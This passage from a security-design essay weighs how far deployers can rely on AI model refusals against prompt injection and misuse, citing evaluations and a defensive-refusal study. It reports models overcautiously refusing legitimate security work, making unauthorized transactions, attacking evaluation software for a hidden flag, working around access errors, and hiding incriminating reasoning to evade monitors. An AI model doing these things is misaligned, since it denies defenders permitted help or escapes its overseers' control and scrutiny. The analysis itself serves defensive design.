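A refusal rate also applies to only one model in one environment, and a deployer can change either without noticing that a protection has gone. In an example from an earlier section, switching between two Gemini models removed the protection against injected calls. Overestimating refusals is also worse than underestimating them. A designer who underestimates them builds a check that wasn't strictly needed, but one who overestimates them leaves a route open to attackers, and ordinary tests miss it because the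 model refuses.

A company that values refusals at zero still trains or buys the most resistant model it can, but it decides which controls to build as if the model would never refuse.

OpenAI's tests support this view even for Astra, a much improved model. OpenAI put Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, where every task could be completed safely. With the default instructions on when to ask for confirmation, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests. OpenAI designed those tests to cause mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But attackers also design their messages to cause mistakes, and a spending limit that failed this often in such tests would not pass a security review.

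The zero rule is easy to follow for payments, because a company can list the accounts it trusts. It is harder to apply to every kind of harm. If a user asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, the harm is in the answer itself, and there is no tool call to check. The designer can add a classifier, but a classifier is also a trained model with a miss rate. A strict version of the rule would value the classifier at zero too, so nobody could offer a capable chatbot to the public.

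Anthropic partly avoids this problem by controlling who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organizations must apply for Mythos through a verification program. Admission does not depend on the model's refusals.

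For everyone else, Anthropic can also send some queries to a less capable model. It did this when it launched Fable 5 in June, redirecting queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If Opus 4.8 fails to refuse one of these queries, the user gets only the weaker model's help. Software still has to recognize which queries to redirect, so this design relies less on refusals and more on detection.

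### The case for counting on them

The opposing view is that although refusals fail, they are still a useful layer, and in some situations the only one. The usual examples are harm in the text itself, harm that the user asks for, and actions that no outside rule can judge. OpenAI goes fairly far in this direction, calling alignment the "primary lever" against misbehavior by its models and describing monitoring as an additional layer. It adds that monitors cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

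Classifiers can also block harmful text, so refusals are not the only layer of defense. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, which used disguised requests, classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did. A developer worried about skilled attackers would therefore get more protection from classifiers.

Most outside controls don't cover the second example, harm that the user asks for, because sandboxes and approval prompts protect the user from other people. Refusals are weak here too. Claude complied in both the 2025 espionage campaign and Anthropic's phishing exercise, and a model cannot verify what a user tells it.

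Information from outside the model can make refusals harder to bypass. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The refusal then depends partly on the account's history, which an attacker cannot change through a prompt, although a new account may have no history.

The argument is strongest where no rule can separate acceptable actions from harmful ones. An email to a colleague may be helpful or may disclose something the recipient should not see, and both use the same tool and the same kind of address. In OpenAI's workplace tests without the confirmation instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 percent of cases and Astra in 3.4 percent. Better training removed about four fifths of the failures, many of them in situations where a permission table would have been hard to write.

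Training can also cover routes that nobody has listed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hid a second flag in the software around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack that software when it could not solve the task. Sol, without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra's restraint carries over to new situations.

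This evidence is limited, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the test had only two planted targets. In another test, models ran into a barrier, such as an access error, during office work. Astra looked for a way around it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. The stakes were mostly low, and outside controls would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. But a company that had run only the first test on Astra would have expected a rate near zero.

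OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes down and less likely to include incriminating details. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. The model's behavior improved, but the monitoring behind it became less dependable, so a design that trusts Astra more because it behaves better is also less likely to notice when that trust is misplaced.

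A team deciding whether to write a rule should value the model's refusals at zero, because a good model is no reason to leave out a check that would work. But where no such rule exists, that value is wrong for predicting how often harm will occur, and the choice of model may matter more than anything else the team does. Outside controls can still limit the damage there without judging the action. For example, a daily quota limits how many emails are sent, whether or not they are honest, and a delay before a transfer gives someone time to cancel it.

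### Refusals that hinder defenders

If refusals are the main protection against misuse, developers have a reason to make models refuse more. Some of the people refused will have good reasons to ask. Security work suffers especially, because defenders study the same malware and flaws that attackers use.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from sanctioned defensive work, using 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts.

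| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

Models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 30.5 percent of the time, and other prompts 11.2 percent of the time. But the words alone predicted refusals poorly. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole prompt did much better, so the models were not simply matching keywords.

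The models refused 21.8 percent of students' prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused prompts to remove the mention, the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Part of that drop may be chance, since models sometimes answer a request on the second try anyway. The effect is still plausible, because attackers often claim authorization, and a model that cannot check the claim may learn to treat it as a warning sign.

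The 12.2 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest. The models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, and the figure counts vague answers as well as outright refusals. Campbell and colleagues also point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent working alone may stop or skip the step. This problem does not depend on the exact rate. At the study's rates, an agent that had to analyze malware and then harden the affected system would get help with both only about 37 percent of the time, if the two refusals were independent.

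The trade-off between refusing malicious requests and allowing legitimate ones persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code's cybersecurity tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and made fewer unnecessary refusals overall. But OpenAI expected the cybersecurity safeguards at launch to create more friction than it ultimately wanted, and it gave the most advanced capabilities to a small group of testers first.

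Classifiers also block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says its classifiers will do this because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 when it published the card. By Anthropic's count, the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions, but that average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for a security team, whose sessions are mostly about the restricted topics.

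During the July intrusion, blocks on hosted models led Hugging Face to analyze the attack with an open-weight model that it ran itself. The models it first tried to use in its defense had their full refusals, even though the agents attacking it had reduced ones. This is one company's experience, and the blocks may have come from filters rather than from the models' training. It is still a good reason for a security team to choose and test a model it can run itself, or to arrange verified access to a hosted one, before an intrusion occurs.

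### Conditions for declared reliance

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, separates deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network rules, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. It advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing. According to the brief, limits outside the agent's reasoning are valuable because no text in the model's context can override them. But it acknowledges that deterministic controls alone may make an agent less useful than its owners want.

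The brief does not say when a developer may rely on the model alone to block a route, and it gives no acceptable failure rates. Its principles do suggest what a responsible decision would require, and the support company can again serve as the example.

The company should first check whether a rule could close the route. It can close the one through the customer's email address by blocking exports to any address that changed in the past week. Leaks of private details in replies are harder to prevent, because a support agent has to mention some details to be useful, and no fixed rule can always decide which ones belong in an answer.

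The company should then limit the damage a failure can do. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted. It cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. It also cites a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. The support agent needs all three to do its job, but the company can restrict which private data it can access. If the software opens only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket and any accounts linked to it, a persuaded agent might reveal a relative's address, but it could not reveal the whole database.

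The company also needs a failure rate measured in its own product, and a limit on how often an attacker can try. If it will accept a chance h that a persistent attacker succeeds, the formula for repeated attempts gives the number it can allow:

k = ln(1 − h) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If h is 1 percent, k is about ten when p is 0.1 percent and one when p is 1 percent. The limit should be stricter than the formula suggests, because attackers who adapt will do better than these figures imply, and those with several accounts get more attempts. A company that cannot enforce any limit should assume that the attacker will eventually succeed and rely on the cap on damage.

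Irreversible actions need more protection. The brief recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight. If the support company had someone read every reply, it would have little reason to use the agent. It can instead have a person read the few replies that draw on a linked account before they go out. For the rest, it can keep records that let it find a leak and tell the customer.

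Finally, the people who bear the risk have to know about it. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers, tool providers and users share. This works only if each of them knows which routes the others have left open. Strangers never see the product's documentation, and Hugging Face, for example, had no chance to accept or reject the risk of OpenAI's evaluation. The case for an outside control is therefore much stronger where a failure would harm someone who is not a customer.

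The support company could state briefly that the model alone decides which details go into most replies, and that a wrong decision can expose one customer's record and the accounts linked to it. It could add that 200 malicious test tickets of this kind caused no leaks with the current model, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1.5 percent. It would also state that this figure no longer applies once it changes the model, the prompt or the tools.
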